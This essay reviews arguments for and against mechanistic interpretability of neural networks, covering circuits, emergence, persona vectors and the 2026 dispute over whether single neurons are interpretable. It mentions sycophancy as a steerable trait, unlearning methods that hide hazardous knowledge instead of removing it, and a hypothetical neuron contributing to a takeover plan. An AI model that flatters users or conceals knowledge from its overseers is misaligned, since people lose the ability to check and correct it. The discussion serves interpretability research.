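Large networks might be the wrong kind of system to explain with circuits, even if circuits in trained networks are easier to find than the hardness proofs suggest. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue this in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons instead, an approach Hendrycks helped develop. They give several arguments, and someone could accept one and reject the rest.

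### Weather, terabytes and edge cases

Hendrycks and Hiscott think that large networks are complex systems, with a huge number of parts and countless weak connections between them, and that this is part of why the networks work so well. Scientists usually study such systems from the top down. Meteorologists don't forecast rain by following every molecule of air, and few psychologists explain what someone did by adding up the contribution of every neuron. A network's outputs may result from many small influences, much like a driver's choice of one parking space over the next, which the driver often can't explain.

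The analogy is imperfect, because researchers can measure every part of a network and rerun it with one part changed, whereas nobody can do this with the molecules in the atmosphere. But Jonas and Kording had that kind of access to the 6502 chip and still learned little from it. A better reply is that weather forecasting also relies on an explanation in terms of parts, though the parts are much larger than molecules. Forecasters divide the atmosphere into cells and calculate how air, heat and moisture move between them.

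Another argument is that the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, over a billion times more than a person can keep in mind, which is roughly a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. Hendrycks and Hiscott add that if a paragraph could capture what a model does, the model could probably be far smaller. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for spotting a pedestrian in a picture, the problem would have been solved long ago.

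This argument, which resembles Lillicrap and Kording's about recognising cats, is a good reason not to expect a short explanation of everything a network does, but a much weaker reason not to expect one for a single behaviour. The account of how GPT-2 small chooses "Mary" over "John" fits into a paragraph, although it leaves out what the MLP layers do. The whole model can't be compressed that much, because most of it does other things.

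Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that compression loses edge cases. Much of a model's complexity handles situations where no simple rule gives the right answer, and those are often the situations where something dangerous happens. They cite the psychologist Bob Rehder, who found that people who try to explain things look for general patterns and may overlook exceptions. As an invented example, suppose an explanation correctly predicts a model's behaviour on 99.9% of prompts. If the model receives a billion prompts a day, the explanation is wrong a million times a day, and an attacker would look for those prompts.

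This is probably their most serious argument, because it applies even to a good explanation. But knowing a mechanism can help people find edge cases. Wang and colleagues' account of the indirect-object circuit led them to sentences in which both names repeat, and GPT-2 small makes far more mistakes on these. Someone who knew only that the model was usually right would have had no particular reason to try them. Still, knowing the circuit doesn't rule out other edge cases that nobody has thought of.

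### A circuit in a 70-billion-parameter model

The remaining argument is that mechanistic interpretability has produced little in more than a decade. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe several methods that caused excitement and then disappointment. Saliency maps are meant to highlight the parts of an image that matter most to a network's decision, but they barely changed when researchers set some of the network's layers to random values. In 2021, researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but in another collection of text it responded most strongly to a different kind. Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority in 2025 after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

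They also cite a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, more than 500 times as many as GPT-2 small. Lieberum and colleagues studied how Chinchilla, when answering a multiple-choice question, gets from the text of the right answer to the matching letter (A, B, C or D). They did not examine how it determines which answer is right.

Lieberum and colleagues used activation patching and related methods, which worked on Chinchilla much as they had on small models. They found a small set of attention heads and MLP layers that directly affected which answer letter the model chose. Some of the heads attended to the correct letter and copied it. The researchers could compress the information these heads used into a few directions without hurting performance on ordinary questions, and those directions seemed partly to represent an item's place in a list, such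 as "the third option".

The tools worked on a large model, but when the researchers changed the question format slightly, replacing A, B, C and D with random letters, this explanation accounted for only part of what the heads did. According to Hendrycks and Hiscott, the work also took months of intensive effort. A critic can fairly add that choosing a letter is one of the simplest things Chinchilla does.

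Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent". That seems too harsh. The modular-addition networks are small, but researchers did learn how they work, though they disagree about some details. Hendrycks and Hiscott's list also leaves out Anthropic's attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had appeared two months earlier. The experiment that changed Haiku's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento" is hard to dismiss, although Lindsey and colleagues found most of their graphs unsatisfying. Overall, the field seems to have explained some narrow behaviours in large models, with considerable effort, but no broad ones.

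### Does anyone have to run the network to find out?

Hendrycks and Hiscott call complex systems emergent, meaning that they have properties that appear only with enough parts. The philosopher Mark Bedau proposed a more exact definition in 1997. He called a property weakly emergent if someone can derive it from the system's parts, rules and outside conditions, but only by simulating the system. Weak emergence, unlike strong emergence, is compatible with the parts fixing everything the system does.

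A standard illustration is the Game of Life, which is played on a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At each step, a living cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. One pattern of five living cells, the R-pentomino, changes chaotically for 1,103 steps before it settles down. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find that number is to run all the steps.

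Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, calls a process computationally irreducible if there is no shortcut to its result. In 2024 he argued that trained networks are built from lumps of irreducible computation, much as a wall can be built from whatever stones someone finds. The stones fit together well enough, but there need not be a neat reason for each one's shape. If he is right, a researcher could trace a network's calculation but shouldn't expect to find a simpler account of why it works.

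However, a system can be irreducible in general and still allow shortcuts for particular questions. The glider, another pattern of five cells in the Game of Life, moves one cell diagonally every four steps. We can therefore predict, without running the game, that it will have moved 1,000 cells after 4,000 steps if nothing gets in its way. This shortcut exists because someone noticed that the five cells form a larger unit that follows its own simple rule. Researchers who look for circuits hope to find similar units in neural networks.

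The networks that pick the largest of four numbers are a more direct example. Gross and colleagues' cubic proof uses facts about how these networks work to show that their average accuracy is at least 95.3%, with about one four-millionth of the arithmetic that brute force needs. So being right at least 95.3% of the time isn't weakly emergent in these networks, though their exact accuracy may be.

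A language model's outputs can probably be divided in a similar way. A single forward pass has a fixed number of layers and takes a fraction of a second, so having to run it is not a serious obstacle. Long answers are different, because each token goes back into the input. To find out what the thousandth token will be, someone probably has to generate the first 999, but they may be able to tell from the prompt alone that the answer will be in French.

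Wolfram has pointed out that systems become harder to train the more irreducible their computation is. Training improves a network through small adjustments, which works only if small changes tend to have fairly regular effects. This is some reason to expect regularities inside trained networks, although it doesn't show that people could recognise them. It is also hard to prove that a behaviour has no simple explanation. If researchers have looked for one and failed, the behaviour might be irreducible, or they might have missed a pattern that would explain it.

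### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

"Emergence" has another meaning in research on language models. In a 2022 paper, Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On some arithmetic tests, for example, models scored close to zero until they reached a certain size, when scores rose sharply. This could be alarming if dangerous abilities appeared in the same way.

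In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
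|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

The left column could rise steadily as models grow, while the right column would stay near zero for a long time and then rise sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored arithmetic answers by how many tokens were wrong, the sudden jumps mostly became smooth curves. They also found that more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under only two scoring rules, both of which give no credit for nearly correct answers.

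That explains many of the jumps, but perhaps not all. In 2024, Du and colleagues compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some tests, models did no better than guessing until they predicted text well enough, and then their scores rose. This happened even when the scoring gave partial credit. Both findings can be correct, since they concern different tests and different ways of comparing models.

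We learn little about circuits from either finding. Bedau's question is whether anyone can derive a network's behaviour without running it, while this dispute is about predicting a large network's abilities from smaller ones. A sudden improvement can also have an understandable mechanism. In Nanda and colleagues' work on modular addition, a network memorised its training sums and then, much later in training, abruptly became good at new ones. They measured the circuit for adding angles and found that it had been forming gradually before accuracy jumped.

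### Levels in between

The complexity objection is most convincing against explaining behaviour one neuron or one weight at a time, which circuit researchers mostly don't do. The indirect-object circuit is made of whole attention heads, each containing many thousands of weights, and the attribution graphs for Haiku use groups of features. Both kinds of unit are more like the cells in a weather model than like molecules.

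Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that models often keep much the same behaviour when entire layers are removed, and conclude that we learn less from individual components than from the organisation between them. But a circuit explanation describes that organisation, by specifying which parts affect which others. Robustness to some kinds of damage also doesn't imply that individual components are unimportant, as the super weights in OLMo-7B show.

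Mechanisms also come in nested levels, as in the engineers' account of the 6502. Someone who wants to know why a program gives the wrong total can stop at the adder and ignore the transistors inside it. Similarly, "this head copies the name it attends to" is an explanation even if nobody has yet worked out how the head's weights do the copying.

How detailed an explanation needs to be depends on what it is for. An engineer who wants to stop a model from choosing the wrong letter in multiple-choice tests could use an account like the one for Chinchilla, without knowing how the model remembers who won a battle. But safety often requires more. To be confident that a model has no harmful behaviour, one would need to know about the parts that nobody has explained, and a collection of good partial explanations doesn't provide that. Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about edge cases still applies here.

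### Explanation from the top

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which looks for directions in a network's activations that go with a trait such as honesty. The usual method is to collect activations from cases where the trait is present and cases where it is absent, and subtract one average from the other:

v = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

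A researcher can then monitor the trait by measuring how far the activations lie along v, or steer the model by adding a multiple of v to them during a forward pass.

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues did this in two small open-weight models for three traits: evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and a tendency to make things up. They asked a model the same questions under instructions that encouraged the trait and instructions that discouraged it, and took the difference between the average activations. They then trained copies of the models on various kinds of text, some of which made a trait stronger. For each copy, they measured how far training had moved the activations along v, and used another language model to score how strongly the trait appeared in the copy's answers.

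The two measurements had correlations between 0.76 and 0.97, so movement along v accounted for between 58% and 94% of the variation in the trait. The researchers didn't need to identify any circuits to find this. However, movement along one trait's direction also correlated with the scores for a different trait, at between 0.34 and 0.86, so the directions weren't very specific. Adding v also made the models show more of the trait, which is evidence that the direction affects behaviour.

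What this leaves unexplained is how the model produces the trait. We can see the gap in the original XOR network by treating "the answer is 1" as the trait. When the answer is 1, the average values of (h1, h2) are (1, 0). When it is 0, they are (1, 0.5). So v is (0, −0.5), and adding it to the hidden units has this effect:

| Input | Normal (h1, h2) | Normal y | (h1, h2) after adding v | y after adding v |
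|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, −0.5) | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, −0.5) | 2 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, −0.5) | 2 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 0 | (2, 0.5) | 1 |

If we read any y above 0.5 as a 1, the steered network outputs 1 for every input, so v works perfectly. But we can't learn from this what h1 does, or why h2 is on only when both inputs are. In three of the four rows, v also gives h2 a negative value, which a ReLU unit can never have. Steering in a language model could likewise work through a state the model never reaches without steering, as in Makelov and colleagues' illusion.

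The mechanism behind a behaviour matters more when two mechanisms produce the same behaviour in tests but different behaviour elsewhere. It may not matter to someone who only wants a less sycophantic chatbot. Hendrycks and Hiscott claim unlearning, which means making a model forget dangerous knowledge, as one of representation engineering's successes. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models that had gone through several kinds of unlearning for hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and looking at individual neurons helped to show how. Someone who only asks the model questions could easily miss the difference.

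Their other results support a mixture of approaches. Steering models with neurons chosen for what they respond to and what they add to the output worked about as well as trained methods. For detecting harmful text, these neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Are single neurons readable after all?

People think large networks are too complex for circuit explanations partly because single neurons seem to respond to unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and the usual explanation has been superposition, the theory that a network has more concepts to store than neurons, so it spreads each concept over several neurons. In an example from Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", while 1 and 3 firing together might mean "chair". Neuron 1 then has no meaning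 of its own, and researchers need something like a sparse autoencoder to recover the concepts.

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was mostly a mistake. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and had helped to establish the view he now rejects. His best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, a 2014 image-recognition network, that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. For years people cited it as evidence that networks mix concepts arbitrarily. Cammarata looked at the images again and concluded that the neuron detects a V shape. It also responds to fox faces, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes inhibit it. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron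 does still detect cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

Cammarata thinks most of the remaining cases come from what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts by detecting one thing and comes to detect related things also during training. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it detected unrelated things. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements to its architecture. In the improved version, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

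#### From 1.7% to 70%

The figures for language models attracted the most attention. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI tried to explain all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, and by its most generous measure only about 1.7% were interpretable. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he now estimates, from a random sample of 500, that about 70% of those neurons have one main meaning. His preliminary estimates for Qwen3-32B, a much more recent model, are higher, but they count poles rather than neurons. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation, and the two sides can have different jobs. About 90% of poles had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood.

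With a sample of 500, a figure of 70% has a margin of error of about four percentage points. This random error matters much less than how Cammarata decided what counts as one meaning.

OpenAI's 2023 project used GPT-4 to write an explanation of each neuron, predict from that explanation when the neuron would fire, and compare the predictions with its real activations. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. The researchers noted that GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did, so some of the low scores were due to GPT-4's weaker explanations.

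The new figures come from judging whether the things a neuron responds to belong together. Cammarata acknowledges that this depends heavily on how loosely related those things can be. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which he treats as related to the same job. Counting weaker activations tends to add more of these related responses, and he advises readers to treat the percentages as a rough guide. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, therefore warns against reading the change from 1.7% to 90% as a like-for-like improvement. The model, GPT-2 XL, was the same in both years, but the tools and the standard for success changed.

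Another risk is that a clever enough person or AI system can find a common theme in almost any collection of examples. Sometimes the theme is clearly real. Cammarata found a neuron that responded to "pr" and also to strings of apparently random characters in web addresses. When he decoded the strings, they contained words beginning with "pr". But a link between steam engines and the Titanic is easier to come up with after seeing both. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports a similar complaint from Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind. He thought the essay defined a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him.

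Nanda's other objection is that knowing some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee knowing all of it. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that might also contribute to a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. The example is far-fetched, but labelling each neuron correctly doesn't establish what the neurons do in combination. The unexplained remainder could also be large in absolute terms. A model with a million neurons has two million poles, so 2% to 4% would be 40,000 to 80,000 poles.

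Other researchers were more dismissive. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Hilton and Cammarata are probably counting different things, since someone can understand what each part of a network does without understanding the network as a whole.

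#### Follow-up tests

Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 10 November 2026), tested whether descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B predict the neurons' activity. AI agents wrote the descriptions, and another model used them to distinguish passages where a neuron fires from random text, with 95% accuracy. Random text is a fairly easy comparison, because most passages have nothing to do with a neuron's topic. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from its description, which repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic. Cammarata is a co-author, so this isn't an independent replication.

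In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the output. They worked in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, separately from Goodfire. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B fires for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but it adds the token "John" in both cases. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally had related meanings, but explaining how the model recalls a fact would still require describing how a large number of them work together.

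An outside group tested a different part of Goodfire's claim. Tigges and colleagues had switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the neurons they studied, and the model's loss, a measure of how bad its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same rise in loss in 23 open models and counted how many neurons each model needed for each token. Four families of models included several sizes of the ordinary kind, in which every neuron is available for every token:

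| Family | Size (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The test doesn't show what the neurons mean. inneratom-ai planned a separate labelling study to check Cammarata's 90% figure but hadn't published it by the end of November.

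Even if every neuron had a clear meaning, an explanation of a large model could still be very complex. At ten words per neuron, a list of the neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for one token would be nearly three million words long, and it would not explain how they interact. That list would cover everything the model does at that token, but a narrower question needs far fewer neurons. For example, about 100 can be enough to control whether a model makes a verb agree with its subject.
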